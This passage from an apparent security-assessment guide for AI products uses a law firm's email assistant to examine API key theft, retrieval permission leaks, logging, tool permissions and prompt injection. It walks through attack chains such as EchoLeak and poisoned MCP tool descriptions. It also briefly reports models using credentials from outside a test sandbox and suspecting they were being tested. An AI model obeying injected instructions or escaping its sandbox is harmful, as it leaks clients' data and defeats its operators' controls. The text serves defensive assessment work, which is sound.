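In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Later campaigns were larger, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The table combines the largest exchange count for each company with any account numbers Anthropic published.

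| Company | Exchanges | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July 2026 | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May–July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before late February 2026 | No separate figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | No separate figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
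| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic can count its own traffic, so its totals are probably more reliable than its attributions, which outsiders cannot easily check. Anthropic also has a stake in the dispute, because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) blamed six companies, five of which are in the table. This gives the attributions some support, though the US government has a stake in the dispute too.

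### Extracting hidden reasoning

People who copy a model particularly want its reasoning, the steps it writes before its answer, because a smaller model learns more from these steps than from the answer. Providers usually hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software returns with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it.

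Attackers took an encrypted block from one conversation, put it into another and asked the model there to write out the contents. This worked because the service could decrypt the block and did not sufficiently check where it came from. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* points out that the attackers did not break the encryption. OpenAI has since closed a route that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. Independent researchers had found similar weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could not repeat their attacks after reporting them. An assessor can harmlessly test for this weakness on any service that hands out encrypted data by taking a block from one account and submitting it from another.

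On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of this kind from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI then found related activity across more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

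### What rate limits and account checks can stop

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time, so a copier has to open more accounts. ETSI gives rate limits as an example of a control against reverse engineering, but the 2026 figures show that they do little against a copier with thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 860 a day, or about one every 100 seconds. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have allowed 100 times as many. The users who tried to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning averaged fewer than four requests each over the two days.

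Identity and payment checks make each new account more expensive, but they don't stop a copier who uses real customers' accounts. Anthropic found that the proxy services behind these campaigns used stolen keys as well as false identities. Copiers can also get around bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

Comparing accounts with one another works better. In February, Anthropic described groups of accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar prompts at coordinated times. Each prompt looked harmless, but together they concentrated on a few valuable skills. Copiers can respond by varying their prompts. They can also mix them with other customers' requests, as one proxy network did across more than 20,000 accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI also advise looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They recommend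 that companies share findings because copiers spread their requests over several providers.

The three agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying could then get worse answers without knowing it. A buyer should ask whether its provider does this, and how a customer could find out and appeal.

The law firm's supplier has an easier task than Anthropic because it knows all its customers. If a partner receives about 150 emails a day, a limit of 300 drafts a day would inconvenience nobody. It would also slow a competitor who bought a subscription to copy the assistant, but a narrow skill such as drafting legal letters may not take many examples to copy. The contract should therefore prohibit using the drafts to train another model.

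Copying can also expose a buyer's data. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Some proxy services save their users' conversations and sell them. If a supplier relies on another company's model, the assessor should ask the supplier for a recent invoice from that company, to confirm that it does not buy access from an unauthorised reseller.

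### Stolen keys

Programs usually identify themselves to a model's interface with an API key, a long string of characters. Anyone who has the key can use the account. Thieves find keys in public code and on badly secured servers, and some sell them to services that resell access to AI models. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for a supposedly unlimited plan.

Suppose that a provider limits a key to 60 requests a minute and each answer to 1,000 tokens. A thief who uses it all day can get:

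60 requests × 1,000 tokens × 60 minutes × 24 hours = 86.4 million output tokens

At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, this costs $864 a day. The actual bill could be much higher because providers also charge for input, which neither limit restricts. Help Net Security reports that a thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or almost $2 a call. At the same cost per call, using a key limited to 60 requests a minute could still cost about $170,000 a day. The operator therefore needs to cap spending as well as requests.

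Request limits slow an attacker down. In May 2026, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's cloud account in two minutes before throttling took effect, according to Business Standard's *LLMJacking*. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, sending that many would have taken more than two days.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, described a theft from its own systems. A researcher had put an AI agent on a website, and a flaw in the site's AI-written code silently turned off the login. An attacker found the site, asked the agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, nobody noticed because METR often uses huge numbers of tokens, had no bill to check and could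 not set a spending limit on the key.

A small company would probably notice sooner but could suffer more. A developer at a three-person firm in Mexico wrote on Reddit that a thief had run up $82,314 in 48 hours on an account that normally cost $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The developer feared the bill would bankrupt the firm.

A cap on each key is not enough if a thief can create more keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around rate limits. So the cap should cover the whole organisation, and anyone who can create keys should need someone else's approval to raise it. Each application should have its own key, which works only for the models that application needs and, where possible, only from the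 operator's own servers.

Alerts based on request volume can miss the start of a theft. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger such alerts. An assessor can check for this by using a test key to send a few tiny requests from an unfamiliar network and seeing whether anyone responds. The operator should then revoke the key while the assessor keeps sending requests, to measure how long it still works.

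### How retrieval can bypass document permissions

Suppose the law firm expands the assistant's retrieval store from policies to all its client files. The firm is advising two rival bidders for a company, with their consent, through separate teams that cannot open each other's folders. The indexing software signs in with an account that can open everything. It splits each document into passages and copies them into a searchable index, but it doesn't copy the folders' permissions.

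A lawyer on the first team then asks, "What are bidders likely to offer?" The software searches the whole index and adds the best matches, including a passage from the second team's file, to the model's input. The model answers with the rival's price. The lawyer could not have opened that file and may not realise where the price came from.

Adding "Never reveal documents that the user may not see" to the system prompt is a weak remedy, because the model already has the text and a user may be able to talk it into answering. Abugharbia and colleagues call access controls inside the model error-prone and easy to subvert. They recommend applying access lists in the retrieval system:

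1. The lawyer signs in, and the wrapper gets the lawyer's identity from the login service. It ignores any claim in the question itself, such as "I'm the managing partner."
2. The wrapper looks up which client files the lawyer may open.
3. The search covers only passages from those files.
4. The model receives the results and writes its answer.

Some systems search everything first and then remove the forbidden passages. This can protect the files, but the search works less well. If the ten best matches all come from the other team's folder, the lawyer gets no answer, even if the eleventh was permitted and useful.

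The index's copy of the permissions can also be out of date. If the firm removes a lawyer from a case at noon and the index updates at midnight, the lawyer can still get answers from the case's documents for 12 hours. Checking the original folder's permissions at each request avoids the delay but makes the system slower. The firm should also restrict who can add or edit documents, since a planted passage can change the answers other people get.

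An assessor can test the filter with two accounts:

1. Create a document containing an invented fact, such as "The Heron bid is £41.7 million", in a folder that only account A can open.
2. Once the software has indexed it, ask about the Heron bid from account A. If A gets no answer, the test has not started working yet.
3. Ask the same question from account B, then reword it, ask for a summary of recent bids and ask for a list of document titles. Repeat each request several times, because answers vary.
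4. Check the retrieval log for B's requests. The passage should not appear there. If it does, the filter failed, and the model merely happened not to repeat the figure.
5. Remove A's permission, ask again from A, and measure how long the answer remains available.

The assessor should test account A first because a system that saves answers for reuse might give A's answer to B. The assessor should also check shared conversation histories, which can contain the figure long after the filter starts working. Agents that fetch documents with their own permissions need further checks, which are covered with the question of what the system itself can access.

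### What the logs must contain

Suppose that a client of the law firm pays a false invoice because the partner sent a draft containing a criminal's bank details. An investigator needs to find out where the details came from, whether the partner changed the draft and which other clients received them. ETSI's logging requirement does not list what each entry should contain. For this case, the firm would need:

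- the time, the user's account and the key or session behind the request;
- the versions of the model, system prompt and settings;
- the incoming email, and an identifier and version for every retrieved passage;
- the model's exact output, since running the request again may produce different words;
- every tool call and its result;
- the partner's edits and the final email;
- recent changes to permissions, prompts and documents, with the names of the people who made and approved them.

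One request number should link the entries, because they may come from several companies' systems whose clocks don't match. The logs should also include refused requests. At the time of the theft, some staff who used METR's usage dashboard could not see its data on rate-limited requests, a possible warning.

To test the logs, the assessor can send the assistant an email containing an invented bank account number, then ask an engineer who knows nothing about the test to trace the number from the assistant's finished draft back to the email. If the engineer needs the assessor's help, the logs are incomplete.

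Complete logs are themselves a security risk. They would hold passages from both bidders' files, so anyone who could read them could get around the retrieval filter. Users also paste passwords and personal details into prompts. In the conversations that Chinese companies forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found names, email addresses and working credentials, including some for a Russian government database.

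The firm can reduce the risk by keeping two logs. The first records accounts, times, versions and document identifiers, and the firm keeps it for a long time. The second holds the full text, encrypted, for a shorter period, and two people must agree to open it for a particular investigation. The first log also records each time the second is opened. Software can remove passwords from the text before saving it, but it will miss some.

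How long the firm should keep the full text depends partly on how quickly it expects to notice an attack. The thief used METR's key for three weeks, so an organisation in METR's position that deleted the text after 14 days would have lost the record of how the theft began. Keeping the text for 90 days would have preserved that record, but if the law firm did the same, an intruder who got into its log could read three months of its clients' correspondence.

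## Access: what the AI system itself can reach

An AI system is also a user of other systems. The law firm's email assistant signs in to the mail server, reads messages and saves drafts, and anyone who gains control of the model's output can do the same. The assessor therefore has to find out what the assistant's own accounts can do.

### A record for each tool

Suppose that the software company offers the firm an upgraded assistant that also manages the partner's calendar and looks things up on the web. For each tool, the assessor records the data it reads, the actions it can take, whose credentials it uses, whether someone can undo the result and who approves it. Once the firm has removed unnecessary permissions, the record might look like this:

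| Tool | Data it reads | Actions | Credentials | Can someone undo it? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The partner's mail | Save a draft | The assistant's own account | Yes, until the partner sends the draft | The partner, for each email |
| Document search | Policies and model contracts | None | The assistant's account, within the partner's permissions | Nothing to undo | Nobody, for each search |
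| Calendar | The partner's meetings | Create, move or cancel a meeting | The assistant's own account | Partly; guests have already received a notice | The partner, if outsiders are invited |
| Web reader | Public pages | Request a page | None | No | Software, from a list of approved sites |

The web reader can leak data even though it only reads pages. To open a page, the software sends the page's address to a server, and an address can contain extra text. A hijacked model could request an address on the attacker's site that includes a client's name and settlement figure. The attacker's server would receive both, even if the page did not exist.

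The assessor should examine each tool and the credential behind it. A tool called "read message" may use a token (a code that lets a program into an account without the password) that also allows deletion. A thief who copies that token can delete mail, even though the model cannot do so through the tool.

If the assistant signs in with the partner's account, it can do everything the partner can, and nobody can tell from the mail server's logs which of them did what. Giving the assistant a single account for the whole firm is riskier, because people can use the assistant to do things they could not do themselves. For example, a trainee who has no right to cancel a partner's meetings could ask the assistant to cancel one. The software should allow an action only if both the assistant's account and the person asking have permission, the same rule that protects retrieved documents. The assessor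 can check this by using a trainee's account to ask the assistant to cancel a test meeting in a partner's calendar.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the system. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as overriding the system's instructions or safety limits, or redirecting the model to the attacker's goals. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot that a manager has already approved a refund. The danger is greatest when the system can do things that the user cannot, so a user would gain little from attacking an assistant that can only open that user's own mailbox.

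In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions where the system will read them, such as in an email, a web page or a comment in a program's code. The user does nothing wrong and may never see the text. This is the main danger for the law firm.

Many operators try to filter out these instructions before they reach the model, but ordinary email is also full of instructions. "Please send me the signed contract" could come from a client or from an attacker impersonating that client. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary. Marking messages as read is one of the assistant's normal jobs, so a filter strict enough to catch every such request would also block much of the firm's legitimate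 mail.

Attackers can also reword a message until it gets through the filter. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attacks tailored to particular defences easily defeated some with a previously reported attack success rate of zero. A filter is still worth having because it stops crude attacks and makes others harder, but a system that reads strangers' emails and can reach clients' files should have other protections too.

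### EchoLeak, from planted email to leaked data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot is an assistant for office workers that can read their emails, files and Teams chats. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like a request to a person, so Microsoft's prompt-injection filter does not flag it. It also contains an instruction not to mention the email.
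2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and writes an answer containing a link to an image, with confidential information in the link's address. Microsoft's software normally removes outside links, but it does not recognise this link's format.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. It blocks unknown websites, so the attacker has routed the link through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the allow list.
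5. The Teams service fetches the image from the attacker's server, which receives the confidential information in the address.

The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to open the email or click on anything. An attacker could make Copilot more likely to retrieve the email by making it very long, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Copilot's software split long messages into pieces, which gave a search more chances to retrieve one.

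Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that customers did not need to act and that there was no evidence of malicious use. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The ratings differ mainly because Microsoft counted damage beyond the vulnerable component.

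According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes from outside content any embedded images and the type of link used in the attack. Microsoft also reportedly lets customers limit Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes close the known route, but Copilot's model still receives instructions and data in the same input. In May 2026, Microsoft issued an advisory for a different Copilot flaw under the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). It is unclear from the title whether the two flaws had similar causes.

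Customers had no update to install and so no version number to check. A buyer of a hosted assistant should ask how the supplier tells customers about such fixes, and whether it searches old logs for signs that someone exploited the flaw.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A hijacked system can leak data if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison, a software developer who has written more than 160 blog posts on prompt injection, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Copilot had all three. It could not send email by itself, but data could leave through image loading, which Microsoft probably never thought of as a way to send data.

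The law firm's assistant originally had all three as well: it could read the whole mailbox, anyone could email it, and it was allowed to send email. The firm can reduce the risk by removing any one of them.

The firm removes the assistant's permission to send email, stops drafts from loading images and limits the web reader to approved sites, so a malicious email can no longer make the assistant send a file to a stranger. It can still make the assistant put one client's settlement figure into a draft reply to someone else, and the figure will leave the firm if the partner sends that draft without noticing.

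**Removing the private data.** The wrapper gives the model only the conversation it is answering. A hijacked model can then reveal little that the sender has not already seen, though someone copied into an earlier message may have written something the sender should not read. The assistant can no longer look up older correspondence. For routine replies, limiting the model's access in this way is probably the best change the firm could make, because it still works when the partner is careless.

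The firm could remove the untrusted content by letting the assistant read only messages from colleagues. A stranger could then no longer reach it directly, although a colleague might forward a stranger's email, and a criminal might steal a colleague's account. The firm would also lose most of the benefit, since it bought the assistant to answer clients.

The test covers data theft, so a system can pass it and still do harm in other ways. For example, a stranger's email could make the assistant put a criminal's bank details in a draft without revealing any private data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" covers more of these cases because its third element also includes any change to another system. Under that rule, an agent that needs all three elements should not act unsupervised.

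The assessor should apply the test to connected systems together. Suppose one agent reads outside email and saves summaries, and a second agent uses the firm's files to write and send weekly reports. The first cannot send anything and the second never reads outside email, but if the second reads the first one's summaries, those summaries can carry a stranger's instructions to an agent that can both read private files and send information out.

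### How often hijacking works

A developer's figure for resistance to prompt injection depends on the attacks used in testing as well as on the model. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests of agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more resistant models at the time. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across malicious instructions while doing an ordinary task.

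The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system. On a separate set of five harmful tasks, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

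The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed tested newer models against many more attackers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Each attacker controlled one email, file, web page or similar source, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without any sign of this in the agent's final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that every model was hijacked at least once.

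The attackers had an unrealistic advantage, because they could see the conversation before their text appeared and knew which action to aim for. But most attempts were failed drafts, which a real attacker can discard. When the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks again, this time on every model, the attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time. An attacker could therefore develop an email against the most resistant model available and have a good chance of success against a weaker one, such as the open-weight model behind the law firm's assistant.

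More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. A supplier that moves to a more capable model still needs to test it for hijacking.

Developers have since reported much lower rates for some uses. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which describes the model's tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* did the same for Claude Opus 5. The table also includes an older result from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

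| System tested | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks by the security firm Gray Swan | 1; 10; 100 | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, limited coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical desktop, no extra safeguards | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical desktop, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
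| Claude Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, browser agent in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Models have become more resistant to attack, though the Gray Swan tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 may have used different attacks. The results for Opus 4.6 show why quoting one number for a model can mislead. It resisted every attack in the coding environment but failed most of the time on the desktop, where an attacker had 200 tries. Anthropic explains that browser agents are exposed partly because they can take so many actions, such as opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

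The zero failure rate observed for Opus 5 applies to Anthropic's software, so a supplier that uses the same model in its own software cannot assume the same result. The 129 scenarios are also too few to rule out a low failure rate, and even a low rate matters if an attacker can try many times. If each different email has an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sends 200 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

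The assessor should ask for results on the exact model, the type of task, the number of attempts and the safeguards that were switched on. Newer results may be available, because Gray Swan repeated its competition several times in 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Gray Swan was also running a public contest against finished agents, including the software around the model, and results of that kind would be closer to what a buyer installs.

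### Comparing the controls

No test shows that a model will always resist hijacking, so the operator has to limit what a hijacked model can do. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents as the third most important priority for AI security.

| Control | What it limits | How it can fail | A quick test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Changes and deletions | Reading can leak data, as with the web reader | Try to change something with the tool's credential |
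| Narrow, short-lived credentials | What a thief can do, and for how long | A thief may also steal the code that renews them | Try an expired credential, then find out where the renewal code is |
| A separate identity for the agent | Confusion about who acted | An administrator may give it broad permissions | Disable it, and check that the assistant stops while the partner can still work |
| Isolated execution | The files and machines that the agent's code can reach | Someone may leave a password inside | Search for credentials from inside, and try to connect to an outside server |
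| Allow list of destinations | Where data can go | An approved service may pass data on | Try to forward test data through each approved service |
| Human approval | Harmful or irreversible actions | People approve out of habit | Add harmless false requests and count the approvals |

EchoLeak got past an allow list because one of the approved services would fetch any URL it received. For every approved destination, the assessor should ask whether an outsider could receive data through it. File-sharing sites and link shorteners are obvious risks, and email is the hardest case. An assistant that may reply only to people already in a conversation can't email data to anyone new, but it can still email data to an attacker who started the conversation.

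Isolated execution matters most for agents that write and run code. The operator gives the agent a sandbox, a closed-off area with its own files and limited network access. A weak sandbox can fail even without an attacker, so an operator shouldn't rely on a model to ignore a password it can reach. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox across more than 1,800 scenarios, and most of the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The newer model also expressed suspicion more often that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

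Human approval is easy to add, but people can easily overestimate how much protection it gives. If the partner receives 150 emails a day and takes one minute to compare each draft with the original, the checking takes two and a half hours. The partner will probably start to skim, and after a few hundred good drafts will expect the next one to be good. Longer tasks are even harder to check. Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents' action logs are often too long and complex for users to inspect effectively, and a hijacked agent may give a plausible but false explanation of what it did.

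Approval works better when people rarely have to give it. The firm could let the assistant save drafts freely but require a separate confirmation whenever a draft contains bank details, an attachment or a new recipient. The wrapper should create the confirmation message from the actual recipient, file and account number. If the model writes the message, an attacker who controls the model can present a harmful action as routine.

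With the firm's permission, the assessor can measure how well approval works by adding ten drafts over a month, each with a wrong but harmless bank account number. If the partner approves seven of them, approval is stopping about three in ten such errors, and the firm should not count it as a strong control.

### Connectors and the Salesloft Drift thefts

Many AI systems reach other services through connectors, which are ready-made links that another company may build and run. A connector usually holds a token for the customer's account. A thief who copies that token can get around the customer's login checks, as with a stolen session token.

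This happened on a large scale in August 2025 to customers of Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the company Salesloft. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests. The attackers first got into Salesloft's account on a code-sharing site, then into the cloud environment where Drift kept its customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used those tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that people had typed into support requests. Google's researchers, who investigated the thefts, estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. A few stolen tokens also gave the attackers access to Google email accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

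The attackers did not need to trick the chatbot's model, so prompt-injection tests would not have revealed the problem. An assessor who reviewed each customer's connectors could have asked why a chatbot's token could export so many records, and whether it worked from any computer. Limiting the token to the few fields the chatbot needed, and where possible to requests from Drift's own servers, would have reduced the damage.

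The software company holds the token that opens the law firm partner's mailbox, and presumably its other customers' tokens too. The assessor should ask where the company keeps these tokens and which employees and programs can read them. The firm's administrator should then practise cancelling the token from the firm's side, because the software company may be slow to act or may itself be under the attacker's control. The administrator should also cancel tokens for connectors that nobody uses, since they bring no benefit and nobody is likely to notice if one is stolen.

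### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives connectors a common format. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools that any compatible AI system can use. The server supplies each tool's name and description, which the AI system adds to the model's input so that the model can choose a tool.

The descriptions are therefore another route for prompt injection. A malicious server could offer a harmless calculator whose description tells the model to first read a private file and include its contents in the calculation. The user might see only the word "calculator". The server's owner could also replace an innocent description after the firm has approved the tool. Chang and colleagues list threats specific to MCP, and they count tampering with tool calls and responses as a way to compromise an AI system's communications.

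MCP makes it easier to connect a tool, but the operator still has to decide whether to trust it. The firm should approve each server separately, as it would any other software, and give each one its own narrow credential. The wrapper should save a copy of the approved descriptions and block a tool if its description changes. An assessor can test this by changing one word in the description of a test tool. If the assistant accepts the change without asking anyone, the server's owner can rewrite the description after approval without the firm reviewing it.

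A server that runs on an employee's computer may be able to open every file the employee can. The checks on downloaded packages also apply to it, and it is safest in a sandbox.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Ordinary account systems distinguish people, who sign in and are responsible for what they do, from programs, which follow fixed instructions. Agents do not fit neatly into either group. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a NIST request for information, argues that because agents choose their own actions, organisations have to trust their judgement as well as their ability to carry out instructions.

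In January 2026, NIST's CAISI asked how companies secure AI agents and measure that security, as MeriTalk reported. In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. It proposed a project to show how organisations can use existing identity standards to recognise an agent, limit what it may do and trace its actions to whoever authorised them. The paper sets no requirements for suppliers to meet, but an assessor can already ask a supplier how it does each of these things.

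For the law firm, a good answer would be that each partner's assistant has its own named account and an employee responsible for it. Each entry in the mail server's log would show the assistant's account, the partner it was working for and the request that led to the action. If the assistant passes part of a job to another agent, the second agent should get its own credential with fewer permissions, and the log should still identify the partner. The assessor can pick one meeting that the assistant moved last week and ask the firm who requested the change. If the log shows only that "the assistant" moved the meeting, the firm cannot tell whether the request came from the partner or from a stranger's email.

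## Checking the answers with evidence and tests

By now, the law firm has dozens of answers from its supplier. An assessor can't test them all, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would do the most harm if false, and ask for stronger evidence for those.

### From a statement to a test

Take the claim "We do not use customer data for training." The supplier could support it with six kinds of evidence, roughly from weak to strong:

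| Evidence | What it adds | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | A promise the firm can put in the contract | The speaker may not know, or may not count users' ratings as data |
| A written policy | A rule with an owner and a date | Engineers may not follow it |
| A certificate or auditor's report | An outsider's view of some of the controls | The audit may have left out the training computers |
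| A configuration export | Proof that the training software cannot read customer logs today | It may have had access last month, or someone may have made a copy |
| A log sample | The data that particular training runs used | The sample may omit the run that matters |
| A test the assessor runs | What the finished model outputs | The model may have learned from the data without repeating them |

The order is only a rule of thumb. A year of logs can be better evidence than one afternoon's test, and a configuration export is weak evidence if the supplier took it from a demonstration system. The assessor should therefore watch an engineer export the settings from the live system.

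The supplier should not choose the log sample. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to get a complete inventory of the models that the company developed or changed during the audit period, then compare it with the training job logs and deployment records before picking a sample. The assessor of the law firm's supplier can also check the cloud company's invoices. If the supplier paid to use AI chips for a weekend in May but lists no model from May, the assessor should ask what it ran on them.

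The firm could test the claim directly by inventing a client with an unusual name and mentioning the client's settlement figure in many emails that the assistant reads. After the supplier releases its next fine-tuned model, the assessor uses another customer's account to ask for the figure. If the model gives it, the firm's data have leaked, through training or perhaps through a shared document store, and either would be serious. If the model doesn't give it, the assessor has learned little, because models often fail to reproduce details from their training data.

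No test can prove that nobody has trained a model on the firm's email. A programmer might have a copy on a laptop, and model weights contain no list of the data used in training. The assessor has to stop checking when the only places left to look are systems they cannot inspect. This happens early when another company hosts the model, since customers rarely see the training logs. The firm then has to rely on the contract and keep its most sensitive email out of the system. The assessor should record exactly what the evidence covers, such as "no customer data in the 5 of 23 training runs examined", instead of "confirmed".

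### What certificates and auditors' reports cover

Suppliers often point to one of three standards:

- **SOC 2** is a type of report by an independent accounting firm, under rules from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but many reports cover only some of these. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months.
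- **ISO/IEC 27001** is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that an outside body found a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. The accompanying "statement of applicability" lists the controls that the organisation chose and its reasons for omitting others.
- **ISO/IEC 42001** applies the same approach to the management of AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation assesses its effects on people.

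All three can show that a company is well organised, but none sets a limit on how often a malicious email may hijack an assistant. A supplier could hold all three and still sell the law firm an assistant with permission to delete the partner's mail.

Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) explains that a SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion, not a certification. A supplier that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" is therefore using the wrong word. Among other things, the auditor judges whether management has described the system fairly and designed suitable controls. The buyer has to read the report to learn what the auditor concluded, and the supplier may release it only under a confidentiality agreement.

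Suppose that the law firm's supplier sends a Type 2 report for January to December 2025. The assessor should check:

1. **The system.** The report might describe the company's older billing product and never mention the email assistant. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) also advises checking whether AI-specific risks were in scope. For the claim about training, the computers that train the models need to be in scope too.
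2. **The period.** If the assistant went on sale in March 2026, the auditor cannot have tested it.
3. **The exclusions.** A report can "carve out" another company's controls, such as those of the cloud company that owns the servers. The assessor then needs that company's own report.
4. **The customer's duties.** The auditor may assume that customers do certain things, such as removing former employees' accounts. If the law firm doesn't do them, the controls may not work.
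5. **The tests and exceptions.** A report can give a favourable overall opinion and still list individual controls that failed.

The wording of the tests also matters, because an auditor who "inspected" the access settings looked at them, while one who only "inquired of management" still has just the supplier's own statement as evidence. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed reports may rely too heavily on such inquiries.

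The auditor also needs checking. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the compliance company Delve of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may hold unreliable SOC 2 or ISO 27001 documents, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denied the allegations, saying that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

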